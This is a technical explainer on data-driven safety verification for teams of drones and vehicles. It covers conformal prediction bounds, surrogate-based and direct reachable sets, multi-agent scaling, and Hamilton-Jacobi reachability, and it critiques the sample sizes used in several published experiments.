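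Engineers have to divide their data because the runs used to set the weights can't also be used to set the threshold. For the pedestrians, Cleaveland and colleagues used 50 runs for the weights and 596 for the threshold. In the F-16 tests, which had 1,000 runs to divide, using 400 for the weights instead of 100 made the bounds slightly narrower, but the coverage varied more from trial to trial because fewer runs were left for the threshold. Using a small share for the weights seems better, at least when there are only 20 or 25 weights to set.

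### Is it really free of assumptions?

Angelopoulos and colleagues describe conformal prediction as requiring no assumptions about the model and almost none about the data. This is fair, but the few assumptions about the data are easy to violate.

The calibration runs and the new run must be exchangeable. Errors usually grow over time, so the time steps within a run aren't exchangeable, and 99 steps of one flight can't replace 99 flights. Calibration flights in calm weather aren't exchangeable with a flight in a storm, and simulated runs are exchangeable with real ones only if the simulator reproduces the real runs' distribution. Vovk's proof of the calibration-conditional guarantee makes a stronger assumption, that the runs are independent and come from one distribution, because it uses the binomial formula to count bad runs.

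Engineers also have to keep the calibration set out of training. In the extreme case, a large network memorises its training runs and predicts them perfectly. Calibrating on those runs would give a threshold of zero, although the network may be off by metres in a new run. A variant called full conformal prediction doesn't need a separate calibration set, but it requires training a new model for every possible outcome of the new run. This is infeasible with 3,000 numbers per run, and Lindemann and colleagues use only the version with a separate calibration set.

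Finally, engineers have to fix the score before they look at the calibration runs. The score includes the surrogate and the weights, so choosing between surrogates counts as changing the score. Suppose engineers have ten equally good surrogates with unrelated errors, calibrate each on the same 99 runs and keep the one with the lowest threshold. They will tend to pick a surrogate whose errors happened to be small on those runs, and on average about 2.9% of new runs will exceed its threshold instead of 1%.

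The same thing happens more gradually if a team finds its bound too wide, retrains the surrogate and calibrates again on the old runs. The simplest remedy is to choose the surrogate on one set of runs and calibrate it on another. Engineers who know in advance that they will compare ten surrogates can also allow each a failure probability of 0.1%, which keeps the total at or below 1% by the union bound. This requires at least 999 calibration runs.

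Even if these conditions hold, the guarantee covers only the errors that enter the score. If a surrogate predicts a run at 50 moments, there are no residuals between those moments, so the guarantee doesn't cover the error there. *Conformal Prediction Regions for Continuous-Time Trajectories under Random Sampling* (2026) extends the bound to the whole run by comparing scores from densely and sparsely sampled versions of the same runs. The method doesn't require a limit on how fast the error can change, but it does require an assumption about the error that even dense sampling misses.

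## Adding the error bound to the surrogate's reachable set

A surrogate's flowpipe covers every starting state, but it describes only the surrogate. Engineers can extend it to the real system, or to the simulator, by enlarging it with the conformal bound on the surrogate's error. The full procedure has six steps:

1. Sample runs from D and set n of them aside for calibration.
2. Train the surrogate and the error weights on the other runs.
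3. Compute the surrogate's flowpipe from the set of starting states X₀.
4. Score the calibration runs and take the k-th smallest score as the threshold q.
5. Enlarge the flowpipe by every error that q allows.
6. Check whether the enlarged flowpipe overlaps the unsafe set at any time step.

Step 5 uses the Minkowski sum, which adds every element of one set to every element of another:

A ⊕ B = { a + b : a in A, b in B }.

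If the surrogate predicts a position between 4 and 7 m and the error is at most 0.5 m in either direction, the sum runs from 3.5 to 7.5 m. A program adds two zonotopes by adding their centres and joining their lists of vectors, which takes almost no time.

### Why a new run stays inside

Let F(x₀) be the surrogate's prediction of the whole run from x₀. Let C be the computed flowpipe, a set of complete runs that contains F(x₀) for every x₀ in X₀. Let E be the box of all errors whose j-th component is at most q/αⱼ in size. A new run x then satisfies

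Pr[ x in C ⊕ E ] ≥ 1 − ε.

The proof is short:

1. The new run's score is at most q with probability at least 1 − ε, by the rank argument. Its error x − F(x₀) then lies in E.
2. The run starts in X₀, so F(x₀) lies in C.
3. The run is the sum of its prediction and its error, so it lies in C ⊕ E whenever the error lies in E.

The claim about the score is the only statistical one, since the other two hold for every run. Therefore, if C ⊕ E contains no unsafe run, the probability of an unsafe run is at most ε. For ε = 1%, the marginal version of this guarantee requires 99 calibration runs, and the calibration-conditional version requires 299 at 95% confidence.

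The proof also needs every run to start in X₀. If 0.2% of runs start outside it, engineers have to add 0.2% to ε.

Suppose every pair of the ten drones stays at least 2.5 m apart in the surrogate's flowpipe, and q limits the error in each position coordinate to 0.3 m. Each drone can be up to √3 × 0.3 = 0.52 m from its predicted position. Two drones can therefore be up to 1.04 m closer together than predicted, which leaves at least 1.46 m between them and satisfies the 1 m rule. With an error bound of 0.5 m, they could be up to 1.73 m closer, which could leave as little as 0.77 m, and the analysis would be inconclusive.

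After an inconclusive result, engineers can split X₀ into smaller pieces or switch from approximate to exact star sets. They can do this as often as they like with the same calibration runs, because any C that contains all the predictions is valid. They need new calibration runs only if they retrain the surrogate.

*Data-Driven Reachability with Scenario Optimization and the Holdout Method* (Dietrich, Devonport and colleagues, 2025) explains why enlarging the set a little more to cover the last 1% of runs is rarely worthwhile. Suppose the starting state determines the run, the starting states are spread evenly over a ball of radius r, and the error changes by at most L per unit of distance between starting states. The 1% of starting states with errors above q may form a smaller ball, in which the error rises towards the centre.

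With two variables, this smaller ball has radius 0.01^(1/2) × r = 0.1r, so the error at its centre can exceed q by 0.1Lr. With the ten drones' 60 variables, its radius is 0.01^(1/60) × r = 0.93r, and the excess can reach 0.93Lr. The extra margin would have to cover almost all the possible variation between the large ball's centre and its edge. Adding samples reduces this margin very slowly, since the number required grows exponentially with the number of variables.

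### One quadcopter, three versions of the method

Hashemi and colleagues published the procedure in 2023. Their surrogate was a one-step network applied repeatedly, with a separate error bound for each predicted number. They tested it on a car following another car (six variables, 50 steps), a hovering quadcopter (12 variables, 50 steps) and a standard test system with seven variables and 200 steps. They later used the same quadcopter to test two revisions of the method:

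| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time steps in five seconds | 50 | 100 | 100 |
| Coverage requested | 99% | 99.99% | 99.99% |
| Surrogate | one-step network, repeated | one network for the whole run | 100 networks, one per step |
| Training time | 2 h 25 min | 2 h 4 min | about 40 s per network |
| Calibration runs | 40,000 | 20,000 | 20,000 |
| Star sets | exact | approximate | exact |
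| Time to compute the set | 7 s | 160 s | 1.4 s per network |

The 2023 quadcopter experiment had too few calibration runs to support its claimed total failure probability of 1%. It predicts 12 × 50 = 600 numbers, so each bound may fail in at most one run in 60,000, which requires at least 59,999 calibration runs. With the 40,000 runs it had, using the largest error in each component as the bound guarantees only a total failure probability of 600/40,001, or 1.5%. The other two experiments had enough runs for 1%, because the car-following system has only 300 predicted numbers and the third system, with 1,400, had 160,000 calibration runs.

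In 2024, Hashemi and colleagues switched to a single score per run, which reduced the minimum calibration set from about 12 million runs to about 10,000. Training took another 40,000 runs, and adjusting the weights took 2,000. The starting positions and velocities varied by 0.2 in each direction. The team divided this range of starting states and computed 64 star sets. All 10,000 test runs stayed inside the enlarged flowpipe.

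The bigger network was too large for exact star sets, so the flowpipe was an over-approximation even before the error was added. In their 2025 paper, *PCA-DDReach*, Hashemi and colleagues replaced it with one network per time step, each small enough for exact sets. Computing all 100 sets took about 143 seconds, slightly less than the 2024 approximate calculation, and the training data grew only to 42,000 runs.

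### Turning the error box

Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the directions in which data vary most. *PCA-DDReach* keeps all of these directions, although engineers often use PCA to discard those with little variation. It rotates the error box to line up with them and centres it on the average error. The 2024 box had to be centred on zero, with its sides parallel to the axes of the state variables.

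A rotated box is smaller when errors occur together. Suppose two drones fly side by side and the same gust pushes both up to 1 m off their predicted paths, but their errors never differ by more than 0.2 m. A box with one side for each drone's error includes errors of +1 m for one drone and −1 m for the other, so the drones could be 2 m closer than predicted. A rotated box with one side for the sum of the errors and one for their difference limits the loss of distance to 0.2 m.

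The guarantee still holds because the score is one number per run and engineers fix the directions, centre and weights before calibration.

The gain in tightness is hard to quantify. Hashemi and colleagues plot narrower bounds for the quadcopter but don't compare volumes. They also changed the box and the star method at the same time, so the plots don't separate the two effects. Every segment in their experiments was a single time step, so the box accounts for errors that occur together within a step but not for errors that persist from one step to the next. Longer segments could account for both.

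The gain in scale is clearer. The team computed a flowpipe for a quadcopter sampled 1,000 times a second, covering steps 500 to 5,000. They trained 451 networks on 20,000 runs and interpolated the rest. Computing each of the 4,501 exact sets took about 0.03 seconds, and computing the error box took about two minutes. For the 27-variable powertrain, the starting set was too large for exact stars, so they had to return to approximate ones.

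### Why the set contains more runs than promised

The 100% coverage in the 2024 quadcopter test is only weak evidence that the set is loose, because a set that covers exactly 99.99% of runs would contain all 10,000 test runs with probability 37%. Another experiment in the same paper, with stronger noise than in the calibration runs, gives clearer evidence. All 10,000 test runs stayed inside the set, even though only about half of the runs had errors within the bound.

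Much of this excess comes from the Minkowski sum, which adds every error to every prediction. A run with an error above q leaves the set only if its prediction was already near the edge and the error points outwards. Suppose the predictions for one position are spread evenly from 0 to 10 m. The error is at most 0.5 m in 95% of runs and spread evenly between 0.5 and 1.5 m in the rest, in either direction. The enlarged set runs from −0.5 to 10.5 m. A run with an error of 1.5 m to the right leaves it only if the prediction was above 9 m, which has a probability of 10%. Averaged over all errors above 0.5 m, the probability of leaving is 5%. Since only 5% of runs have such errors, the set contains 99.75% of runs, more than the 95% required.

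Two other systems in the 2024 paper fit this explanation. Hashemi and colleagues started an oscillator from a square only 0.005 wide, so all predictions were nearly the same and almost every large error led out of the set. Coverage was 99.99% for both the errors and the set. Another system started anywhere in a square 1 wide, and coverage rose from 95.05% for the errors to 96.31% for the set.

Approximate star sets further enlarge the reachable set. The error box does too, because its corners combine the largest allowed errors in all components at once, which may never happen in a real run.

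A poor surrogate enlarges the set further, but the set remains valid. *Data-Driven Reachability Analysis via Diffusion Models with PAC Guarantees* objects that the coverage of surrogate-based methods degrades with model error, but this is true only before calibration. *Probabilistic Robustness Analysis in High Dimensional Space* (2025), which applies the method to networks that label every pixel of an image, more accurately describes the result as correct but conservative.

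Engineers can measure the actual coverage by testing the finished set on fresh runs. Dietrich and colleagues recommend this in their 2025 paper and call it the holdout method. It consists of counting the runs that leave the set and applying the binomial bound, which is valid however the set was built. In the experiment with stronger noise, for example, the 10,000 test runs show with 95% confidence that at most 0.03% of such runs leave the set. The conformal guarantee for that set was only 70% and did not apply to the stronger noise.

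A loose set can therefore support a much stricter claim than the one engineers calibrated it for. They could deliberately use a small q, check that the set contains no unsafe states, and then use fresh runs to estimate how often the system leaves it.

In *Probably Approximately Correct Guarantees for Data-Driven Reachability Analysis*, Dietrich, Krasowski and Arcak (2026) compared the holdout method with conformal prediction on a two-variable oscillator. With 1,500 fresh runs and a one-in-a-billion chance of error, the holdout method bounded the share of runs outside the set at 2.3% on average. The conformal bound was looser, at 2.8%, because it had to hold for every possible number of runs outside the set. They recommend the holdout method for tight bounds and see conformal prediction as useful mainly for repairing a poor set.

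### Why not just count collisions?

If engineers need fresh runs anyway, they could count unsafe runs instead of computing reachable sets. To show that the probability of an unsafe run is below 1%, the zero-failure test needs 299 runs, all of them safe. The surrogate method needs as many runs for calibration and tens of thousands more for training.

For a single unsafe set fixed in advance, the surrogate method can certify only teams that would also pass the direct test. Suppose q is the largest of the 299 scores. Every calibration run then lies inside C ⊕ E, because it starts in X₀ and its error lies in E. If C ⊕ E contains no unsafe run, none of the 299 calibration runs was unsafe, so the team passes the zero-failure test on the same data. The same holds if engineers disregard the two largest scores, because at most two calibration runs can then lie outside the set, and the matching direct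 test allows two failures.

The reverse doesn't hold, because a perfectly safe team can pass the direct test while its loosely computed flowpipe overlaps the unsafe set. Engineers should count the unsafe calibration runs before they compute any sets, because the surrogate analysis can't succeed if there are too many.

Training the surrogate also takes much more computing time than running the simulations. In the 2023 quadcopter experiment, Hashemi and colleagues trained the surrogate for 2 hours and 25 minutes and simulated 40,000 calibration runs in 273 seconds. At that rate, 299 simulations take two seconds, and they could have run nearly 1.3 million in the time they spent on training. If all of those were safe, the failure probability would be below about 0.0002% with 95% confidence.

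Collecting runs from real drones is slow. If each flight takes ten minutes including preparation, 299 flights take about 50 hours and 40,000 take 278 days. But only the calibration runs have to come from the real system. Engineers can train the surrogate on 40,000 simulated runs and calibrate it on 299 real flights, and the resulting guarantee applies to the real drones. Any mismatch between the simulator and reality increases the residuals and widens the reachable set.

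### What engineers can do with a set

The usual argument for the set is that it works for many unsafe regions at once. A new run stays inside the set with probability at least 1 − ε, and so avoids every region outside it. If engineers later add a no-fly zone, they only have to check whether the zone overlaps the set.

By itself, this argument is weaker than it sounds, because direct tests can also cover many regions if engineers list them beforehand and divide α among them. For 1,000 regions and a total α of 5%, each test may be wrong with probability 0.005%, which takes 986 clean runs instead of the 299 for a single region. A million regions take 1,673. Engineers can also use stored runs to test a region proposed later, such as the space occupied by a newly built crane, as long as nobody used those runs to choose its position.

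The set is much more useful when the region is chosen by looking at the data. Suppose a planning program has to route a delivery drone through the airspace of the ten drones. If it has only 299 recorded runs, it can look for a path through the gaps between them. It will often find one, and that path will have zero collisions in the recorded data however dangerous it is. Each path chosen this way therefore needs a new test. If the planner instead avoids the enlarged flowpipe, the guarantee covers any path it chooses, assuming the ten drones fly as they did before and don't swerve to avoid the delivery drone.

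A reachable set can also help engineers find faults. If the flowpipe overlaps the unsafe set at step 31 because drones 3 and 7 may come too close, engineers know which pair and which moment to examine. With exact star sets, they can trace the overlap back to the starting states that cause it in the surrogate. They can then simulate runs from those states to find out whether the danger is real or comes from the error box. A test with 299 clean runs shows that failures are rare but gives engineers no failure to examine.

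### Sets built without a surrogate

None of these uses requires a surrogate, because engineers can fit a set directly to the sampled states. In 2025, Dietrich and colleagues did this for the states of a six-variable quadrotor after five seconds of flight. They used 1,000 runs to fit a set made of smooth, rounded shapes and another 2,000 to test it. They found that at most 1.9% of runs end outside the set, with a one-in-a-billion chance that this bound is wrong. The calculation took less than a minute. Another method, which reuses the fitting data to compute the bound, gave 5.1% and took about five and a half hours.

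Sets for whole runs are harder to fit. In one test, a tube was fitted to 1,500 runs of a simple two-variable system and checked against another 1,500, of which 138 (9.2%) left the tube at some point. The bound was 14.4%.

Direct fitting can also handle systems far too large for star sets. *Data-Driven Reachability Analysis via Diffusion Models with PAC Guarantees* uses a network that learns to remove artificial noise from sampled states. The network makes larger errors on states unlike those in its training data, so the size of its error can serve as a score. Tests included a chemical reaction model with 8,192 variables. However, the guarantee applies to each time step separately. If 0.1% of runs may be outside the set at any one step, up to 5% may be outside it at some point in 50 steps. It is also difficult to check whether such a set overlaps the unsafe set, because the network scores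 one state at a time and engineers would have to search all the unsafe states for one with a low score.

A surrogate has a clearer advantage if the controller or the starting states will change. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conformalized Data-Driven Reachability Analysis with PAC Guarantees*, fit a model that predicts a run from its starting state and the commands the controller gave. They compute a flowpipe that allows every command within set limits, and add a calibrated error box. Reaching 95% coverage with 95% confidence takes at least 59 calibration runs, however long the runs are.

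The flowpipe already accounts for a new controller's commands if they stay within the limits. The noise stays the same, so only the model's error can change. Huang and colleagues changed both the controller and the starting states in tests on a five-variable linear system and a two-variable nonlinear one. Average coverage stayed above 99%, while sets calibrated directly on the states lost coverage.

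The surrogates of Hashemi and colleagues don't have this advantage. Their only input is the starting state, so the network also learns the controller's behaviour, and a new controller requires new training and calibration runs. But allowing every possible command makes the flowpipe include manoeuvres that no sensible controller would make. For ten drones that can each steer anywhere within their limits, the sets would probably overlap within a few steps.

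Direct counting is the better choice for a finished team and a fixed requirement such as the 1 m rule, since it needs fewer runs and a loose set can't make it fail. If a planner needs a set for a system that won't change, fitting one directly and testing it on fresh runs is worth trying first, at least for a few variables. Training a surrogate makes most sense if engineers want to trace dangers back to starting states, or if they expect to change the controller and have the resources to train a model that takes the controller's commands as input.

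## Reachable sets for many agents at once

Computing a flowpipe gets harder as the team grows, but some parts of the work grow much faster than others. For drones with six state variables each, the numbers are:

| | Growth | 2 drones | 10 drones | 100 drones |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Numbers in the joint state | linear | 12 | 60 | 600 |
| Pairs to check | quadratic | 1 | 45 | 4,950 |
| Weights in a network layer with as many inputs and outputs as the joint state | quadratic | 144 | 3,600 | 360,000 |
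| Pieces after halving every starting range | exponential | 4,096 | about 10¹⁸ | about 4 × 10¹⁸⁰ |
| Grid cells with ten values per variable | exponential | 10¹² | 10⁶⁰ | 10⁶⁰⁰ |

Linear and quadratic growth are usually manageable, since a computer can check 4,950 distances in a fraction of a second, but exponential growth usually isn't manageable even for ten drones.

Larger controller networks can make reachable sets more numerous or looser. Doubling the number of drones roughly doubles the number of controller neurons, which can square the worst-case number of exact star sets. Approximate methods avoid this growth in number, but their sets get looser. *Formal Safety Verification and Refinement for Generative Motion Planners* (2025) puts the practical limit for neural-network reachability at controllers with hundreds of neurons, because the sets for larger ones are too conservative.

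### Separate sets lose the distance between drones

The least computationally demanding way to avoid the joint set is to compute a separate set for each drone. Ten sets with six variables each are far easier to handle than one with 60, but they don't show which positions occur together.

Suppose drone A is between 0 and 1 m along a line, and drone B stays exactly 2.5 m ahead of it. B is then between 2.5 and 3.5 m. Taken separately, these two ranges include an impossible case where A is at 1 m and B is at 2.5 m, a gap of only 1.5 m. In fact, B is at 3.5 m whenever A is at 1 m. A set for the relative position, B minus A, contains only the true gap of 2.5 m.

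The difference matters once engineers add the surrogate's error. If each drone can be up to 0.3 m from its predicted position, the gap between two drones can shrink by up to 0.6 m. The guaranteed gap is then 0.9 m using the separate sets and 1.9 m using the relative position, so engineers can prove that the drones stay 1 m apart only by using the relative position.

A joint zonotope also keeps this information, because the two drones' positions can share a coefficient. If the positions are A = 0.5 + 0.5a and B = 3 + 0.5a, the a cancels and the difference is 2.5 m. Enclosing each drone in its own box loses this information.

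They can also calibrate the error of the relative position directly, instead of adding the errors of the two drones. Like the rotated error box, this gives a smaller bound if a gust pushes both drones the same way. For the ten drones, the score is then the largest of 6,750 weighted errors (45 pairs × 3 coordinates × 50 steps). Adding drones doesn't increase the number of calibration runs needed, but it tends to raise the threshold because the score is the maximum of more errors.

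### One vehicle at a time

Separate sets work better if the distance between agents is a state variable. *Scalable Forward Reachability Analysis of Multi-Agent Systems with Neural Network Controllers* (Gates, Newton and Gatsis, 2023) studies a line of vehicles, each following the one in front. Each vehicle's state variables are its speed, its acceleration and the difference between its actual and desired following distance. A neural network with two layers of 15 neurons controls each vehicle.

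The program keeps one box of possible states per vehicle. To compute vehicle 4's next box, it needs only the current boxes of vehicles 3 and 4, because no other vehicle affects vehicle 4 within one step. It finds the highest and lowest possible values of each variable by solving six optimisation problems, in which quadratic inequalities replace the ReLU neurons. It can compute the other vehicles' boxes in parallel.

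Gates and colleagues compared this with treating the whole line as one large system:

| Vehicles | One vehicle at a time | Whole line at once |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.9 s | 4.0 s |
| 2 | 7.0 s | 75 s |
| 3 | 11.6 s | 563 s |
| 4 | 14.2 s | 3,637 s |
| 5 | 20.8 s | 41,025 s |

For five vehicles, the split method took 21 seconds instead of more than 11 hours. Gates and colleagues report that both methods gave the same bounds, so using separate boxes did not reduce accuracy here. It would probably reduce accuracy more for drones described by their absolute positions.

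The largest example had nine vehicles over five 0.1-second steps, after a sudden change in the target speed. The boxes are guaranteed to contain every state the vehicles can reach from the starting ranges, but the proof covers only half a second and needs linear equations of motion. The method can also allow for uncertainty in those equations, and 1% uncertainty made the boxes larger. A second example, a power grid with four generating areas, covered three one-second steps.

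*Efficient Interaction-Aware Interval Analysis of Neural Network Feedback Loops* (2023) analyses lines of up to 50 vehicles, with 200 state variables in total. Only the leader has a neural controller, and the other 49 follow with a conventional tracking formula. The example shows that interval methods can handle many state variables, but it doesn't test them with many neural controllers.

### Working backwards from a collision

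Forward reachable sets can falsely indicate collisions between agents that have learned to avoid each other. *Collision Avoidance Verification of Multiagent Systems with Learned Policies* (Dong, Omidshafiei and Everett, 2024) shows this with one moving agent and one stationary agent. The moving agent passes on one side or the other, depending on where it starts. A convex set, which has no dents or holes, that contains both routes must also contain the space between them, where the stationary agent is. The program therefore reports a possible collision, although the agents don't collide in any of the simulated runs.

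The convex shape causes this problem, not the forward direction. Engineers could split the starting set into a part that leads left and a part that leads right, but the number of parts could double with each encounter.

Dong and colleagues instead start from the collision set C and compute P, the set of states from which the controllers steer into C in one step. If P lies entirely inside C, the agents are safe:

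1. Suppose the agents are not in collision now, so their state is outside C.
2. Their state is then also outside P, because P lies inside C.
3. They are therefore not in collision one step later, and the same argument applies to every later step.

This proves safety for an unlimited time, provided the agents stay in the region that the program analysed. A forward flowpipe can prove safety only up to its last step.

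The program computes P as the possible positions of agent 2 relative to agent 1. P would be useless in fixed coordinates because two moving agents can collide anywhere. The program encloses P in a polygon by finding how far P extends in each of several directions. Each direction requires solving a mixed-integer linear program, an optimisation problem in which some variables can only be 0 or 1. Each ReLU neuron that could be either on or off adds one such variable.

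The method proved the pair with the stationary agent safe. It could not do the same for two moving agents whose networks imitate reciprocal velocity obstacles, a standard avoidance method. The networks had learned from a million examples and had a mean squared error of only 0.001, but this did not guarantee safety. The computed set P extended beyond C, so the pair failed the check. Two million random simulations confirmed that some states in P lead to a collision, mainly where the agents' paths to their goals cross.

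Computing P took 11 seconds for this pair. During operation, the agents use a much simpler check, which takes 1.4 milliseconds, to find out whether their current positions, known only approximately, could lead to a collision at the next step. One step gives little warning, so Dong and colleagues also compute sets for up to five steps back.

For more than two agents, the method checks every pair separately. With ten agents, each pair took about 322 seconds, so checking all 45 pairs would take about four hours one after another, or just over five minutes in parallel. These agents were not trained to avoid each other, so the test shows how the computing time grows but doesn't prove that a team of ten is safe.

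Checking pairs is valid here, even though each controller reads the positions of all ten agents, because the problem for each pair lets the other eight agents be anywhere in the region. A proof for the pair therefore holds wherever those eight are. However, the program may reject a pair because of positions that the other eight never take.

### Hamilton-Jacobi reachability

The methods so far analyse controllers that already exist. Hamilton-Jacobi reachability asks a different question, namely whether any controller could keep the team safe from a given state. Let l(x) be the safety margin in state x, such as the smallest distance between two drones minus 1 m. The value V is the lowest margin in the rest of the run if the drones act as well as possible. Over K steps, a program computes it backwards:

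V_K(x) = l(x),  
Vₖ(x) = min[ l(x), maxᵤ Vₖ₊₁(f(x, u)) ].

Here f(x, u) is the next state after command u if there are no disturbances. The maximum selects the best command, and the minimum keeps the lowest margin along the trajectory.

Suppose a drone has to stay 1 m from a wall. It flies towards the wall at 2 m/s and can reduce its speed by 1 m/s at the start of each one-second step. If it starts braking 2.5 m from the wall, it slows to 1 m/s, moves to 1.5 m and then stops, so V = 0.5 m. If it starts braking at 1.5 m, its margin is still positive, but it can't stop before reaching 0.5 m, so V = −0.5 m. The states with V at or below zero form the backward reachable tube, from which even the best controller can't avoid an unsafe state.

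The value function also provides a controller, which always chooses the command that leads to the highest next value. If an opponent tries to cause a collision, the formula also includes a minimum over the opponent's commands.

In continuous time, the two lines become a partial differential equation:

min[ ∂V/∂t + maxᵤ ∇V · f(x, u), l(x) − V ] = 0,

where f(x, u) is now the rate at which the state changes. Programs traditionally solve it on a grid. Lin and Bansal (2023), in *Verification of Neural Reachable Tubes via Scenario Optimization and Conformal Prediction*, consider this impractical beyond about five variables. Three cars, each with two position coordinates and a heading, already have nine. A grid with 50 values per variable would need 50⁹ cells, or about 2 × 10¹⁵.

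A common shortcut is to solve the problem for each pair of cars and combine the unsafe sets. This can miss danger, because a pairwise Hamilton-Jacobi solution only shows that each pair has some way to avoid a collision, and these ways may conflict. Suppose two cars are closing in on a third from the left and right. The third car could escape the left one by turning right and the right one by turning left, so both pairs look safe, but it can't do both. Dong and colleagues avoid this mistake because their controllers are fixed.

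### Learned value functions

Somil Bansal and Claire Tomlin captured such three-way conflicts in *DeepReach* (2020) by training a neural network to represent V. In their example, one vehicle pursues two others. The network takes a state and a time as inputs, and training penalises it wherever its output doesn't satisfy the differential equation. Because the equation replaces training runs, engineers have to know the dynamics. The computing resources needed depend on how complicated V is rather than on the number of grid cells. *Enhancing the Performance of DeepReach on High-Dimensional Systems through Optimizing Activation Functions* (2023) also describes the combined pairwise sets as often inaccurate for three vehicles.

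The network is a surrogate for the value function, and like any surrogate it makes errors. If it outputs +0.1 where the true value is −0.1, it marks an unsafe state as safe. Lin and Bansal's earlier paper, *Generating Formal Safety Assurances for High-Dimensional Reachability* (2022), found such states in a learned safe set for three cars.

Engineers can correct this by raising the threshold from zero to some δ and trusting only states where the network's output exceeds δ. In the earlier paper, Lin and Bansal raised δ until no sampled state in the remaining set led to a collision. A few bad states can then make the set very small. In one comparison in *Bridging Model Predictive Control and Deep Learning for Scalable Reachability Analysis* (2025), two of the learning methods had no verified safe states left.

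### Scenario optimization and the share of unsafe starts

The correction uses scenario optimization, which enforces a requirement on a random sample of cases instead of on all possible cases. For example, engineers might look for the smallest q such that the surrogate's error is at most q in all n sampled runs. This q is the largest sampled error, which is also the conformal threshold. The theory then bounds the probability that a new run violates the requirement. With only one number to choose, this bound is the same as the calibration-conditional guarantee for the largest score.

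Lin and Bansal's 2023 method tolerates some failures. They draw n starting states from the learned safe set, simulate the learned controller from each, and count the number k that lead to a collision. They then use n and k to compute an exact binomial upper bound on the share of unsafe states in the set.

They derive this bound from both scenario optimization and conformal prediction, and prove that any conformal problem with a separate calibration set can be rewritten as a scenario problem. Both derivations treat k as fixed in advance, although it depends on the samples. Coppola and Mazo warn against this, but it does no harm here because the binomial bound holds for any k.

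In one test with three cars, 731 of 3,684,118 sampled starts led to a collision. This shows with 90% confidence that at least 99.979% of the set is safe. Tolerating failures also let Lin and Bansal certify a larger set, whose volume rose from 0.56 to 0.81 when they lowered the required safety level from 99.999% to 99.974%. They used α = 10⁻¹⁶ for this comparison, so engineers could try 1,000 values of δ on the same data and still have a total error probability of at most 10⁻¹³.

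They then retrained the network on simulated runs to predict the lowest margin that its own controller achieves, penalizing overestimates 1,000 times as heavily as underestimates. For the three cars, the volume certified as 99.99% safe grew only slightly, from 0.782 to 0.8. The visible gains were largest where the third car was between the other two. Retraining helped far more with a simulated rocket that had to avoid no-go zones, raising the certified volume from zero to 0.19.

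These percentages are shares of starting states in the certified set. They equal the probability of a safe run only if runs start in that set and their starting states follow the distribution used for sampling. The result also assumes that all three cars use the learned controller.

More recent learned value functions cover more variables, but not many more agents. *Bridging Model Predictive Control and Deep Learning for Scalable Reachability Analysis* includes a 40-variable system, but that system isn't a team of vehicles. *Gradient-Free Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Scalable Safety-Critical Control* (2026) trains two pursuers and an evader, with ten variables in total. The learned evader escaped conventionally controlled pursuers in all 50 trials, but learned pursuers caught it in 42% of runs.

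### Two racing drones

*From Global to Local* (Smith, Deglurkar and colleagues, 2026) combines a rough certificate for a large region with finer checks during flight. In the simulation, one drone must overtake another before a gate without entering its downwash. The two drones have 12 state variables in total, and the opponent follows a fixed conventional controller.

For the large region, the team sample 158 pairs of neighbouring starting states, apply the same commands to both states in a pair, and record the largest distance between the two paths at each step. Suppose this distance never exceeds 0.2 m, and the safety margin changes by at most 1 m for each metre between the paths. If the run from one starting state has a margin of 0.5 m, runs from neighbouring states should then have a margin of at least 0.3 m.

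The number 158 comes from a formula for the required sample size,

n ≥ (2/ε)(ln(1/α) + m),

with ε = 10%, α = 0.1% and m = 1, where m is the number of quantities to be chosen. For a single bound, this is more than necessary, since (1 − ε)ⁿ ≤ α needs only 66 samples. But the certificate uses a separate bound for each time step and needs all of them to hold in the same run. For 30 steps, m is 30 and the formula gives 739 pairs. The 158 pairs therefore don't support the stated 10% for a whole run.

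If the drone leaves the certified region, the program draws a ball around the nearest certified state and simulates 158 runs from starting states inside it. If any run fails, it shrinks the ball and tries again with new starting states. Repeating a test until it passes makes a false pass more likely, and Smith and colleagues leave a proof for the whole procedure to future work. The added risk is small here, because a ball in which 10% of starting states fail would pass a single round with probability 0.9¹⁵⁸, about 6 × 10⁻⁸.

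Outside both regions, a conventional planner tries to steer the drone back, without any guarantee. This fallback was active in 38% of steps. Over 500 simulated starts, the combined method succeeded more often than the other controllers tested. However, it took an average of 126 milliseconds per step on a powerful workstation, and a step lasts only 100 milliseconds. Smith and colleagues point out that their bounds apply to the states they sampled from, which may differ from those the drone meets in a race.

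### Agents that nobody controls

A self-driving car can't read the controllers of the cars around it, so it has to forecast what they will do. In *Multi-Agent Reachability Calibration with Conformal Prediction*, Muthali, Shen and colleagues (2023) start with a neural network that forecasts how other cars will accelerate and turn. They put an interval around each forecast and use Hamilton-Jacobi reachability to compute the set of places each car could reach if its commands stay within that interval. The self-driving car then plans a path around these sets.

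The program adjusts the intervals during driving, widening them by an amount proportional to 1 − α after each miss and narrowing them by an amount proportional to α after each hit. For α = 1.7%, one miss widens the intervals as much as about 58 hits narrow them. This drives the long-run share of misses towards α without assuming exchangeable data. But the guarantee only covers the average over time, so misses can still cluster in the most dangerous minute of a drive.

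To limit the chance that any of N cars leaves its set to γ, Muthali and colleagues use

α = 1 − (1 − γ)^(1/N)

for each car. This assumes that the cars act independently given what has happened so far. For γ = 5% and N = 3, the result is 1.695%, while the union bound gives 1.667% without the assumption. They could have dropped the assumption at almost no cost.

The program includes only the three nearest cars, partly to keep the calculation fast. On 100 recorded traffic scenes, all three stayed inside their sets 96.2% to 98.5% of the time, depending on the length of the forecast. But the average set grew from 39 m² at half a second to 3,713 m², or about half a football pitch, at three seconds.

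In another 200 scenes, the planned car had no collisions and covered 54% of the distance to its goal on average. This shows only, with 95% confidence, that the collision rate in such scenes is below 1.5%. The other cars replayed recorded movements, so they couldn't react to the planned car.

### Sets exchanged during flight

*Robust Safety Assurance for Robotic Swarms Using Decentralized Collision Verification* (Phillips, Tran and Bradley, 2026) reports the largest outdoor test among these works, with eight quadrotors. Each drone computes a box that contains all its possible positions over the next four seconds. It broadcasts the box by radio every half second and brakes if the box overlaps one received from another drone. In a team of N drones, each drone makes N − 1 comparisons, so its own work grows linearly with team size.

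The team tried to force collisions 140 times by sending all the drones to the same point. The program detected every attempt, on average 3.2 seconds before the drones would have collided.

These are separate sets, so they have the same weakness as the example above. Each box also covers the full four seconds at once. If drone A flies at 2 m/s and drone B stays 2.5 m ahead, A's box is at least 8 m long and overlaps B's, even though the drones remain 2.5 m apart. This imprecision is acceptable for an emergency brake in a widely spaced team but not for close formation flight.

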